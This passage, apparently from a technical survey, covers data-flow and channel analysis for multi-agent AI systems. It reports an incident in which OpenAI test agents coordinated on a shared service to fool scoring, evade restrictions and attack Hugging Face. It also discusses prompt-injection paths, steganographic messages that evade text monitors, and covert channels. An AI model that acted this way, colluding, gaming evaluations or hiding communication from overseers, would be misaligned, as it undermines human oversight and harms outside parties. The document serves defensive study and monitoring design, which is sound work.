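By the time of publication, 23 of the findings had received CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for publicly known security flaws. This is a kind of outside check that neither ChainFuzzer nor AgentRaft reports, but the number of identifiers doesn't measure precision or recall.

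### Where real flows drop out

Lin and colleagues describe AgentRaft's graph as an over-approximation of all the sensible ways to combine an agent's tools, but in their own test it contained only 301 of the 321 real links between tools, or 94%. Most of the missing links involved unusual data formats or dependencies that the tools' descriptions did not mention. A path needs all its links, so if links went missing independently, the graph would contain only about 82% of the real paths with three links.

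Both tools can also lose real flows at other stages:

| Stage | How a real flow can be lost |
|---|---|
| Choosing sensitive tools | The dangerous operation is not in the catalogue |
| Linking tools | Data passes in a form that the rules do not recognise |
| Filtering | A language model judges the link or chain implausible |
| Making the chain run | The agent keeps choosing other tools |
| Testing | The test input fails where a different input would succeed |
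| Judging the result | The judge overlooks a leak or considers the data necessary |

ChainFuzzer's catalogue, for instance, covers web requests, commands, templates and databases, but not functions for sending email. If Mailer's tool used an ordinary email library, ChainFuzzer would not treat it as sensitive, and the results would omit the support desk's most important sink.

The language-model filter is the most worrying stage because it removes chains it classifies as ones an agent would not follow to complete a realistic task, and an attacker is not limited to realistic tasks. A filter might have discarded the workflow in Costello's experiment at ServiceNow because no sensible user would design it.

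Even without an attacker, plausibility is hard to judge. Wu and colleagues, for example, consider it unreasonable to summarise a document with one tool and then create a database index with another. But a developer might use that sequence to make the summaries searchable.

ChainFuzzer's 91.5% precision covers only the chains its filter kept, so it doesn't measure how many real chains the filter removed. Finding that out would require testing a sample of the discarded chains. AgentRaft's 94% gives some indication, because it covers the links that remain after its own filter, but its agents were small and the test did not involve attackers.

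Neither tool's list of candidates is sound, even for the operations in its catalogue, because the language model that discards some chains may discard real flows. The list may also include flows that never occur. The list of confirmed flows is an under-approximation except where the results are misjudged. In a sample of data fields from leaking runs, AgentRaft's judges marked 634 as over-exposed, but 16 of those were necessary.

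A company can avoid losing chains at the filter by using the language model to decide which chains to test first instead of which to delete. Chains that look implausible would stay on the list, marked as untested. The company should also keep the 175 chains that ChainFuzzer could not make run, and record how many clean runs each of the others has had. This list would be longer, but still as complete as the rules that produced it.

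### Building the graph from recorded runs

An analyst can also start from the running system instead of predicting paths and then testing them. The analyst records what happens and uses the records to build what security teams call a provenance graph. Its nodes are things such as agents, programs and files, and its edges are events in the order they happened.

Wei, Shen and colleagues describe one such system, MAScope, in the conference poster *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*. It writes each event as

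*e* = (*s*, *r*, *o*, *t*),

where *s* is what acted, *r* is the operation, *o* is what it acted on and *t* is the time. For example, (Intake, write, notes, 10:02) and (Mailer, read, notes, 10:05) together give a path from Intake to Mailer.

MAScope combines records of the agents' messages and tool calls with records from the operating system. It needs both because an agent's log might show only that the agent ran a script, while the operating system's records show which files the script opened and where it sent them. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* points out that system-level records, in turn, lack the agents' roles, their messages and the purpose of the work they delegate.

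In the poster's case study, a web agent downloads a document, a coding agent uses it to update a script, and a third agent runs the script, which sends a private key to an outside server. MAScope links these events and raises an alarm because a secret has left the system and nothing in the user's request explains why. This is one worked example, and Wei and colleagues give no detection rates.

Recorded graphs can reveal channels missing from the static model, such as the customers' replies that the support desk's original description omitted. But they cover only the runs that took place and the events that someone chose to record.

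A recorded graph can also include flows that did not happen. According to the survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a causal link between two events in such a graph does not necessarily mean that data passed between them. For example, Mailer may have read Intake's note at 10:05 and ignored it. A path in the graph therefore confirms, at most, that the data was delivered.

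*SentinelAgent* (2025) combines the two approaches. It starts with a static graph of the interactions that a system permits, then monitors the running system for abnormal behaviour in the agents and the connections between them.

### SafeFlow

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) builds its graph while the agents are working and uses it to stop harmful actions. It is meant for cases where each agent's task looks harmless but the combination does not. For example, one agent might read a password file, another reword its contents and a third email the result.

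SafeFlow uses a language model and a set of simple rules to label the request, with labels such as "reads sensitive data" or "sends data outside". It passes these labels along with every message and tool call. It delays any irreversible action, such as sending an email, until it has checked the whole path. It blocks the action if protected data would leave the system, unless the task requires the transfer and the recipient is authorised.

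On four sets of test tasks, SafeFlow reduced the average share of attacks that succeeded from 69.3% without protection to 12.7%. When the researchers disguised the attacks with four known methods, between 19% and 32% succeeded. With SafeFlow, the system completed about 91% of harmless tasks, compared with 95% without protection, and the false-positive rate rose from 1.4% to 5.9%. SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 language-model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful job.

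SafeFlow copies a label to the next agent whether or not that agent uses the labelled text, much as a static analysis does, so its graph over-approximates the flows within a run. A blocked action is therefore not a confirmed flow in the strict sense. SafeFlow is also unsound, because a language model may fail to attach a label. The rules applied after labelling are deterministic given the labels and the graph.

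### What a system has to log

MAScope and SafeFlow need different records:

| | MAScope | SafeFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity | Messages, tool calls and the user's instruction | Plans, messages, tool calls and earlier safety decisions |
| Computer's activity | Programs started, files read or written, code changed, network traffic | Only what the agent system reports |
| Matching | Synchronised clocks and shared identifiers, such as file names | Links between each task and the messages and tool calls it produced |
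| Timing | As events happen | Before any irreversible action goes ahead |

A normal chat log would not be enough for either system. At the support desk, it might show the ticket and the reply but not which notes Mailer read.

Detailed logs create their own privacy risk because they copy sensitive data into another store. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested agents built on five models, using 100 scenarios for each. For every model, sensitive data appeared in the logs in more than 60% of the scenarios. A company that records everything its agents read should protect the logs as carefully as its customer database.

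### Auditing only the final output

The main experiment in *AgentLeak* shows how much a company can miss if it checks only its agents' final messages to users. The experiment used 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. In a typical scenario, the agents had access to 29 pieces of sensitive information but needed only three for the task. A coordinating agent passed work to a second agent, and both could use a shared memory. The researchers ran each scenario with five models and obtained 4,979 usable runs.

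In 2,076 of the runs (41.7%), the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory contained sensitive information that the task did not need. Such information appeared somewhere in 68.9% of runs, so an audit of final outputs alone would miss about 60% of the runs that had a violation. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that output-only audits miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs, including those with no violation.

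These violations occurred even without an attack. The agents' messages contained unneeded sensitive information in 69% of runs with no attacker and 66% of runs with the strongest kind of attacker.

Readers may disagree about whether all of these are violations. The study counts a leak when a second agent in the same system receives a diagnosis it doesn't need, even if no person ever sees the message. The researchers defend this strict standard by citing privacy laws that limit internal sharing and the risk that someone might later gain access to the messages. A company concerned only with data that leaves its systems would count far fewer violations.

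The rate also varied between models, from 24.8% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.6% with GPT-4o. All five models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different. But an audit of final outputs misses anything that stays in internal messages, whichever model is used.

Reading the messages would have been enough to find the hidden cases in this experiment, because whenever the shared memory contained unneeded information, so did a message or the final output. In the support desk, reading only the messages could miss a flow, because Intake can affect Mailer through the notes without sending it a message.

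Auditors also have to look for more than exact copies. On a labelled test set, a search for planted markers found 8% of the leaks, while a method that added pattern matching and a language-model judge found 93%.

### The Android precedent

Researchers faced a similar problem with Android apps, which can send each other private data, such as the phone's location, through messages called intents. FlowDroid (Arzt et al., 2014) tracks private data through an app's code without running it. On a set of small test apps with known leaks, it found 93% of the leaks, and 86% of its reports were correct.

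IccTA extended this kind of analysis to flows between the components of Android apps. An early paper on it, *I Know What Leaked in Your Pocket* (2014), reports 147 such leaks in 3,000 real apps with a precision of 88.4%, which corresponds to 130 real leaks and 17 false alarms.

These results suggest that most flagged flows can pass a careful check, but finding a valid path in the code does not show that a user or attacker can make the app follow it. Tools may also do worse outside their developers' own tests. *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?* (2018) compared six tools, including FlowDroid and IccTA, and found that four did not meet some of their claims about features or accuracy.

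Checking flows becomes even harder as the number of programs grows. *Collusive Data Leak and More* (2017) analysed flows between 110,150 real apps, which form about six billion pairs. That is too many to run, so static analysis had to narrow the search first. The number of possible pairs grows in the same way when agents can discover one another, as they did at ServiceNow.

### Comparing candidates, confirmations and cost

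The table sets the tools that test by running beside three that relied on people reading code.

| Tool | Candidates | Confirmed | Method of checking | Reported cost of test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainFuzzer | 2,388 chains | 365 flaws | Running the programs | 120.8 million tokens and 68 hours for 20 programs |
| AgentRaft | 608 paths | 347 paths | Running the agents | 1.15 million tokens and 29 minutes for 150 requests to one agent |
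| AgentFlow | 4,357 findings | 73 of 100 sampled | Reading the code | No test runs |
| IAL-Scan | 74 findings after filtering | 68 findings | Reading the code | No test runs |
| IccTA | 147 leaks | About 130 leaks | Precision reported for real apps | No test runs |

AgentRaft's 57% is the only figure from test runs that gives the share of candidates confirmed, because AgentRaft counts paths both before and after testing. It is not comparable to AgentFlow's 73% precision, since AgentFlow's reviewers checked whether the code contained a vulnerability, while AgentRaft's judges checked whether an agent sent unnecessary data in one of five runs. IAL-Scan's 92% differs from both because Hou and colleagues calculated it after a language model had filtered the candidates.

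Token use is no easier to compare. ChainFuzzer used about 331,000 tokens per confirmed flaw, while Lin and colleagues report about 12,000 per leaking path for AgentRaft. But ChainFuzzer's figure covers the whole process on 20 existing programs, including repeated attempts to make each chain run. AgentRaft's figure comes from the 150 unusually productive requests to one agent built by AgentRaft's developers. If all 3,035 of its requests averaged as many tokens as those 150, the full test would have used about 23 million tokens, or 67,000 per leaking path. The two tools also look for different problems, and getting an agent to include an unnecessary phone number is usually easier than getting it to run a stranger's code.

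A company could produce a more useful figure for its own system by taking a random sample of all the candidates, including those that a filter would discard, and giving each the same number of runs. The share confirmed would estimate a lower bound on the analysis's precision, and any confirmed flows among the discarded candidates would be real flows that the filter misses.

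## Channels that the analysis does not model

Sampling the candidates that a filter discards can reveal paths the filter should have kept, but not paths through a channel missing from the model, because no candidate passes through that channel. A sound analysis doesn't reveal the missing channel either, since its guarantee covers only flows within the model.

### The support desk without its notes store

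If an analyst forgets to model the notes store, a filter at Planner seems to cover every way a ticket could affect an outgoing email. The company might then install that filter and remove an older one at Mailer because it looks redundant.

The new filter removes 99% of planted instructions from the text that passes through Planner, so the company expects about one planted ticket in 100 to succeed. But in 30% of jobs, Intake also copies the instruction into the notes, and Mailer follows it if it arrives by either path. If the two paths are independent, the attack succeeds with a probability of

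1 − 0.99 × 0.70 ≈ 0.31.

The real risk is about 31 times the company's estimate, and even a perfect filter at Planner would leave it at 30%.

Running the whole system would probably expose the mistake, because the real Mailer reads the notes regardless of what the graph contains. Ten runs with a planted ticket would all fail to expose it only about 3% of the time. But a company that trusts the analysis may see no reason to do those runs, and testing the filter alone would show that the filter works.

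### What models leave out

A graph like AgentFlow's covers what developers declare in the code they write with a framework. Four kinds of channel often lie outside it:

| Missing channel | Why the code may not show it | Support-desk example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared services | Each program mentions only its own connection to the service | All four agents write to one error log, and Records reads it when a query fails |
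| Tools bound at run time | A settings file or remote server supplies the tools when the agent starts | Someone gives Mailer a calendar tool after the analysis |
| Outside websites | The agent chooses the address during the run | Intake posts a question on a courier's public forum, and Planner later finds it in a search |
| Agents run by other organisations | The company can't read their code | The courier's agent answers Mailer's email, and the answer arrives as a ticket |

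Shared services are easy to miss when a company runs many copies of one program. A graph built from the code contains each agent once, however many copies are running. If a company ran a separate copy of a four-agent support desk for each of 50 clients, and all 50 copies used the same error log, an analysis of the code would show four agents and no connection between the desks.

An agent's channels can depend on its settings as much as on its code. In the research systems that OpenAI describes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents in some workloads were supposed to run without internet access or tools, while agents in others needed limited browsing or software installation. An analyst would need the settings for each workload to know which channels its agents had.

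Outside websites are the hardest channels to list. In 2026, researchers found that agents had been using an obscure German wiki to swap answers and techniques for getting round their restrictions. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the company has acknowledged the incident. Clark reports about 18,000 posts by agents that were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits and says the agents used the largely dormant site for roughly two months. Volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). An analyst listing the websites the agents were expected to use would be unlikely to have included a dormant wiki, and would have recorded the agents' web access as read-only.

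Some newer analysers look more closely at a program's effects on the outside world. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes AgentSecGraph, which starts from sensitive operations and adds evidence about trust boundaries and external effects. This evidence can help an analyst notice that information leaves the program. To find a flow between agents, the analyst also needs the graph to have an edge for when the information returns, as another agent reads what the first one left.

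The analyst can represent another organisation's agents as a single node and assume that anything the node sends back may depend on everything it has received. This is imprecise, but it keeps possible flows through those agents in the analysis without requiring access to their code.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

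Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared resource between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

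The resource was an internal service that the agents needed for ordinary work. According to METR, it was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI reports that agents had begun leaving notes for one another there in May, using access that the company had given them. Agents later exploited security flaws to reach the internet, but they didn't need any flaw to leave those first notes because the configuration already allowed that flow.

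A graph of the agents' code would probably have missed the connection between them, because the graph would show one agent with its task and tools, and no other agent it could affect. An inspector could have checked every agent separately without finding the connection. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson), the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist concludes that safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to groups.

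METR documented much more than the delivery of messages. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. METR had no matching group of agents without the board, so these figures don't measure the board's influence precisely. But the agents' recorded reasoning and their use of one another's discoveries make it very hard to explain the attack without the board.

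METR relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and expects that some errors went uncaught. It also found that the agents in those transcripts had passed some information outside the main board, including through outside services, so even a complete record of the board would have missed some of their communication.

The incident also shows why a channel can go unused for a long time. OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board. Agents with tasks they couldn't complete had the most reason to look for help, and a graph of channels would not show which tasks were impossible.

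### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have known for decades that it is hard to list every channel. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how a customer can use someone else's program without the program passing the customer's data to its owner. The program could save the data in a file for its owner or send the owner a message. It could also hide information in the bill amount, or slow the computer down in a pattern that another program can detect.

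Lampson sorts these channels into three groups:

- **storage**, which the program can write and another program can read;
- **legitimate channels**, which the program needs for its job, such as the bill;
- **covert channels**, which nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the computer.

At the support desk, the notes store is storage, the text of an email is a legitimate channel, and the time when Mailer sends the email is a covert channel.

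The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other. Lampson calls this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposes that any program a confined program calls must be trusted or confined too, and that the customer must determine what the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could calculate the bill, and the owner could accept or refuse it. If enforcing these rules would take too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit the capacity of the covert channels.

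These rules work only for channels that someone has identified. Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, and he based his own argument on the examples he could think of. He thought that storage channels were fairly straightforward to block and that the main difficulty was finding all the storage.

The service in the OpenAI incident was storage in this sense, but it also proved difficult to block. On 5 and 6 July, after discovering that agents had compromised the service, OpenAI restricted how agents could use it. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave notes there. A model that listed only the known ways of writing to the service would have been out of date within days. Treating the service itself as a channel would have avoided this problem.

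### Why a small leak can do great harm

Lampson's fallback was to limit how much a channel can carry. If each message can reveal at most *C* bits, then *n* messages can reveal at most *nC* bits. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, accepts this limit on information but argues that it need not limit harm when the communicating programs are strategic agents. The argument can be set out as follows:

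1. Some channel remains, because removing every channel would also prevent useful work.
2. The sender chooses what to reveal according to the effect it will have.
3. The sender and receiver share enough knowledge to agree on what a signal means without using the channel to discuss it.
4. Some highly damaging fact about the data takes only a few bits to state.
5. The agents can therefore spend the remaining capacity on that fact, so a strict limit on leakage may leave the worst possible harm almost unchanged.

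The agreement in step 3 relies on Schelling points, which are choices that stand out to people who cannot communicate. For example, two friends who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the main railway station.

Suppose a customer's record contains 8,000 bits, and the company allows only one bit of it to affect each email. Mailer can write either "Your parcel is late" or "Your parcel is delayed". One bit of the record shows whether the customer is away from home, and revealing it to a burglar would cause harm *h*. For simplicity, the other bits are harmless. If a fault makes the choice of words depend on one bit picked at random, one bit leaks and the expected harm is *h*/8,000. If Mailer deliberately uses the choice to show whether the customer is away, and the burglar knows the code, one bit still leaks but the harm is *h*.

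Schroeder de Witt says that a limit on leakage still limits harm if one can show that the sender is not strategic, that the agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on a damaging fact, or that the channel's capacity is smaller than the information in the most damaging fact.

One objection is that researchers in quantitative information flow already measure leaks by their value to an adversary as well as by the number of bits. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this work but notes that its models specify in advance what is valuable, while strategic agents may decide for themselves what is valuable. An analyst who knew all the damaging facts could still use the older methods to bound the harm. The argument is therefore stronger against relying on the number of bits alone than against quantitative analysis in general.

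### How well the premises hold

The premise that some channel remains is very plausible for agents that have to work together, such as Planner and Mailer, but less so for agents with unrelated tasks. The ExploitGym agents did not need to communicate, so giving each its own copy of the shared service could have removed the main channel without stopping the work. Faint channels, such as the load on a shared machine, might have remained, but Lampson notes that these can be very slow. Agents can also hide messages in ordinary text. Schroeder de Witt cites methods that a monitor who only reads the text could not practically detect, but says that none has general guarantees against a monitor who deliberately alters the text.

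Some agents choose messages for their effect, as those in the OpenAI incident did. METR found that they shared information to help one another fool the test's scoring system, and that some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. However, they had room for tens of thousands of messages, so the incident doesn't show what they would have done with one bit. An ordinary Mailer has no goal that leaking would serve, but an attacker's ticket could give it one. The ticket could also tell Mailer what code to use, so the agents would not need a Schelling point.

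The evidence that shared knowledge can act as a channel is promising but incomplete. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games. Preliminary work suggests that independent agents do this more reliably when they have shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge, but part of that work is an anonymous paper that has not yet been published. Copies of the same model start with an advantage because they share their training. OpenAI reports that the agents that found the new way to leave notes in July had been trained while an earlier message board existed. Training may therefore give agents a common habit that does not show up in any message from the current run.

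A small amount of information can do harm. Schroeder de Witt's examples include a medical diagnosis and whether someone is likely to default on a loan. Limiting a channel's capacity may not keep such facts secret, but it can prevent harms that need much more information, such as the theft of a large body of source code. The agents on OpenAI's message board shared about 6,000 files, which a strict limit would have made far harder.

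An analyst should not remove a possible flow from the list just because it can carry little information. For example, FIDES can release yes-or-no answers. Counting them limits how much of a record can leave, but a company using it also has to check which question each one answers.

Schroeder de Witt suggests that effective protection may depend more on agents' incentives and shared knowledge than on better monitoring, though he concedes that it is unclear how anyone would control shared knowledge. It seems too early to abandon monitoring. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own judgment after the event. Agents that hid their intentions would be harder to catch, but these agents often wrote theirs down.

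### The cost of counting every shared resource

If nobody can list every method of communication, an analyst can instead assume that agents will communicate through anything they share. Every resource that one agent can write to and another can read then counts as a channel, whatever its purpose. For a resource *s*, let *W* be the set of agents that can write to it and *R* the set that can read it. The number of ordered pairs in which one agent could affect another through *s* is

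|*W*| × |*R*| − |*W* ∩ *R*|,

where the subtraction removes agents paired with themselves. The support desk's notes store has two writers and two readers, and Records is both, so it permits 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 pairs. A resource that 1,200 agents can both read and write permits

1,200 × 1,200 − 1,200 = 1,438,800 pairs.

A reviewer who spent one minute on each pair and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 12 years to read the list. Reading it would be of little use, because the list would include every possible pair and would not show where to start.

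Gregory and colleagues measured monitoring by the number of links, which grows in the same way. If 1,200 agents were all linked directly, there would be 719,400 two-way links to watch.

Cutting off access to every shared resource would avoid the long list but would also stop much of the work. The ExploitGym agents needed software from the shared service, just as Mailer needs background from the notes.

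### Reporting by resource

The same analysis can produce a single warning for the shared service: "1,200 agents that should be isolated can all write to this service and read from it." The graph needs one node for the service, with 1,200 edges in and 1,200 edges out. An analyst can still use it to check any particular pair of agents.

To decide which resources deserve a warning, the analyst needs to know which agents are supposed to communicate directly. Let *P* be the set of those ordered pairs. The analysis flags a resource if

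there are agents *a* ∈ *W* and *b* ∈ *R* with *a* ≠ *b* and (*a*, *b*) ∉ *P*.

For agents that should be isolated, *P* is empty, so the analysis flags anything that one of them can write and another can read. For the support desk, *P* contains the four permitted transfers. The analysis flags the notes store because Intake can write to it and Mailer can read it, although Intake is not permitted to transfer work to Mailer. The company would learn that its check at Planner can be bypassed.

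A warning about a resource is useful because the resource usually has an owner who can change it. The owner could give each agent a separate copy, prevent agents from writing to the resource, or record everything they write. Separate copies would remove all 1,438,800 pairs at once. The warning also stays manageable as the system grows, because adding 100 agents would create 249,900 new pairs but no new warning.

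The method still depends on finding the resources. An analyst can start with network rules and permissions, which show what an agent can reach, including resources its code never mentions. A service described as read-only should count as writable if anything an agent does there leaves a trace that another agent can see. The analyst can represent the whole public internet as one node, connected in both directions to every agent with web access. This covers the German wiki even if nobody knows it exists.

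A company that follows these rules will get warnings about logs, caches and other services that look harmless. But it will get at most one warning per shared service, so a company with 200 of them would have at most 200 warnings to read. It could then decide which channels to close and which to keep and monitor. Closing them all may make monitoring harder. The Indian Express reports that the researchers behind the DeepMind swarm argue that agents deprived of legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones.

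The people who receive a warning also have to understand what it means. OpenAI's responders had linked the shared service to an improvised message board in late June, but the company says the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. Readers are less likely to dismiss a report that agents are leaving notes on an internal service as a curiosity if it also explains that those agents were supposed to be isolated and that all of them can read the notes.

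## Using possible flows as early warning of risk

An early warning is a finding that reaches people before harm occurs and changes what they do. OpenAI's responders knew of the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face, but that finding did not change their actions enough to prevent the attack. At the support desk, a scan before launch could show that text from tickets can bypass Planner. That finding would be an early warning if it led the company to put its filter in Mailer instead.

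Static analysis can warn of risks in time because it runs before the system does. Getting people to act on those warnings is harder, because a company with hundreds of possible flows can't close them all. It needs a reason to act on some of them before anyone has confirmed them.

### Risk factors and failures

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) distinguishes risk factors from failure modes. The Australian government commissioned the report and published it in August. A risk factor is a condition of a deployment that makes a failure more likely. A failure mode is a specific way the system can go wrong when one or more risk factors take effect. An organisation can have several risk factors and still run its agents successfully.

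Some of the risk factors they list are visible before a run. This table adds a last column showing where a static analysis could look for them.

| Risk factor | A failure it can lead to | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pass free text to one another | One agent misreads another | Handoffs with no fixed format |
| Agents share a base model | Agents agree on the same wrong answer | The model named in each agent's settings |
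| No agent checks the result against the original task | An early error reaches the final output | Workflows with no checking step before the end |
| Agents can delegate work to one another | An agent carries out an unauthorised request | Permitted transfers and calls |

Other risk factors need evidence about behaviour. For example, code doesn't show how readily a model gives up a correct answer when other agents disagree with it.

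A possible flow is evidence of a risk factor. It makes some failures more likely if it is real, but it may be a false alarm.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the government's summary of the report, describes an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed and been corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, even though people kept telling them that it had never existed. A static analysis could have shown beforehand that every agent could write files that the others would read, but it could not have predicted that an agent would invent a list.

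### Untrusted text and secrets at the same exit

One structural sign is an outward action, such as sending an email, that both untrusted input and sensitive data can reach. An attacker who wants to steal data needs all three. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, express this sign as a policy in Datalog, a language for querying databases. In words, the policy works like this:

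- an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event;
- an event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries one;
- the policy denies any action that sends information outside, is tainted and carries a secret.

The first two rules are recursive, so they apply however many steps back the untrusted input or the secret lies.

Their tool, FORGE, applies such rules while a system runs. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, and checks each outward action before releasing it. Like a sound static analysis, it assumes that a model's message depends on everything in the conversation.

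An analyst can find possible flows by applying the same rules to a static graph, with agents, tools and stores in place of events. The static version flags Mailer's email tool because tickets and customer records can both reach it. FORGE checks each email separately, so it would allow a reply about opening hours if that reply did not depend on a customer record.

Both versions would also flag the reply about the late parcel, even though that reply should depend on a ticket and a record. The company would need a narrower rule, such as one that allows an email if it contains only the customer's own order and goes to the address on that customer's account.

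Tests of FORGE show that the sign often appears in legitimate work. On the AgentDojo tasks, with a prompt that repeated the user's request, adding the rule reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 83.7% to 62.5%, a loss of about a quarter of the harmless work the agents would otherwise have finished. Under a stricter information-flow policy, they completed only 33.2%. The sign is a good reason to inspect a design, but a company that treated every instance as a failure would lose a lot of useful work.

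### Downstream agents, cut nodes and new paths

Another sign is how many agents lie downstream of a possible fault. For an agent *v*, the downstream set is

*D*(*v*) = {*w* : some path leads from *v* to *w*}.

In the original support desk, a fault in Intake could affect three other agents, and a fault in Mailer could affect none. The number of agents a fault could affect doesn't measure the harm, though. Records has only two agents downstream, but a fault there could expose the customer database.

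A cut node is one whose removal breaks every path from a source to a sink. An analyser finds cut nodes by deleting each node in turn and checking whether the source can still reach the sink.

| Node removed | Can a ticket still affect the email? | Can a customer record still reach the email? |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | No | Yes |
| Planner | Yes | Yes |
| Records | Yes | No |
| Notes store | Yes | Yes |
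| Mailer | No | No |

Mailer is the only node where both flows can be cut, so it is the natural place to check outgoing email. However, a single faulty check there would leave both flows open.

The analyser should also compare its results before and after each configuration change. Suppose the company lets Mailer write to the notes so that it can record what it has sent. Records reads the notes and can pass their contents to Planner, so Mailer can now affect both agents. This raises the number of possible flows between agents from seven to nine, and a reviewer needs to look at only the two new ones.

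The comparison should also report any check that information can now bypass, since a change such as adding the notes store can open a route around Planner without creating new pairs.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose rescanning an organisation's agents at regular intervals and whenever someone commits a change to their configuration. They would check separately for new versions of the underlying language model, because its provider can change it without any change to the organisation's files. A new model could make an agent more likely to follow a planted instruction without changing the graph, so the organisation would have to repeat its influence tests to find out.

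### HalluProp

A graph shows where an error could spread but not how likely that is. *Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HalluProp, which tries to estimate that likelihood before the agents exchange any messages. It predicts hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, but not leaks or hijacked actions.

HalluProp first compares each agent's role prompt with the user's question to estimate the agent's own risk of error, *π*ᵢ. For each link, it then estimates *t*ⱼ→ᵢ, the probability that agent *j* passes an error to agent *i*. This estimate depends on both agents' roles and on how many links each has. The combined risk for agent *i* is

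*h*ᵢ = 1 − (1 − *π*ᵢ) × ∏ⱼ (1 − *t*ⱼ→ᵢ *h*ⱼ),

where the product covers every agent *j* with a link to *i*. The formula treats an agent as correct only if it makes no error of its own and receives none from the others.

Suppose Mailer has a 5% risk of its own. Planner has a combined risk of 20%, Intake has one of 10%, and each passes on half its errors. Mailer's combined risk is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 19%.

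The calculation assumes that errors arrive independently. But Planner may have got its error from Intake, in which case Mailer receives the same error twice. Loops cause a similar problem. If two agents each have a 10% risk of their own and a 50% chance of passing an error to the other, the chance that the first agent ends up wrong is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%. HalluProp repeats its calculation so that errors can travel several steps. After three rounds it gives 17%, because it counts the first agent's own error again when that error comes back from the second.

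Training may offset some of this, since HalluProp learns its transmission values from recorded outcomes. But that means it needs labelled runs from earlier systems, which an ordinary static analysis does not need.

Lin and colleagues tested it on general-knowledge, mathematics and medical questions with four older models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B. They linked the agents at random, with link probabilities from 25% to 100%, and let them interact for three rounds. They counted an agent as hallucinating if its answer was wrong.

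HalluProp's average AUROC was 84.6%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen agent that fails gets a higher score than one that succeeds, and guessing would give 50%. The average was lower on the medical questions, between 74.5% and 81.2% depending on the model. Without the part of HalluProp that models the spread of errors, the AUROC for GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 84.8% to 66.9%, which suggests that the links carry useful information about risk.

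Two features of the test probably made prediction easier than it would be at a company. Some role prompts contained irrelevant or deliberately misleading text, which HalluProp could detect by comparing the prompt with the question. Wrong answers were also common. On average, 78% of the three agents that HalluProp ranked highest gave wrong answers.

The share of warnings that are correct depends heavily on how often agents fail. An AUROC of about 85% allows a threshold that catches roughly 80% of failing agents and wrongly flags roughly 25% of the others. At those rates, 76% of warnings are correct if half of all agents fail, but only 6% are correct if 2% fail.

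The researchers also used the scores to pick the highest-risk agent and give it a more cautious prompt. Average accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 63.5% for the best method that waits for the agents' answers. A cautious prompt might help whichever agent receives it, so a test of the score itself would compare this result with giving the prompt to an agent chosen at random.

HalluProp took less than a second per question, while the methods that wait for answers took 53 seconds or more. This speed makes it a plausible way to decide which agents to check first, but its percentages should not be used to make decisions about costs until someone has compared them with failure rates in the system being analyzed.

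### The Recursive Governance score

Narayanan and Nagaraj's score is meant for banks that keep an inventory of their AI agents. Each agent starts with an inherent risk

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*,

where *I* is the harm it could do, from 1 to 10, *A* is its autonomy, from 1 to 5, and *T* is a score for its tools, capped at 20. The highest possible value of *R* is 38. If agents upstream have failed a test or been blocked, the score rises:

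composite risk = *R* + 15 × (failed agents upstream) + 5 × (blocked agents upstream).

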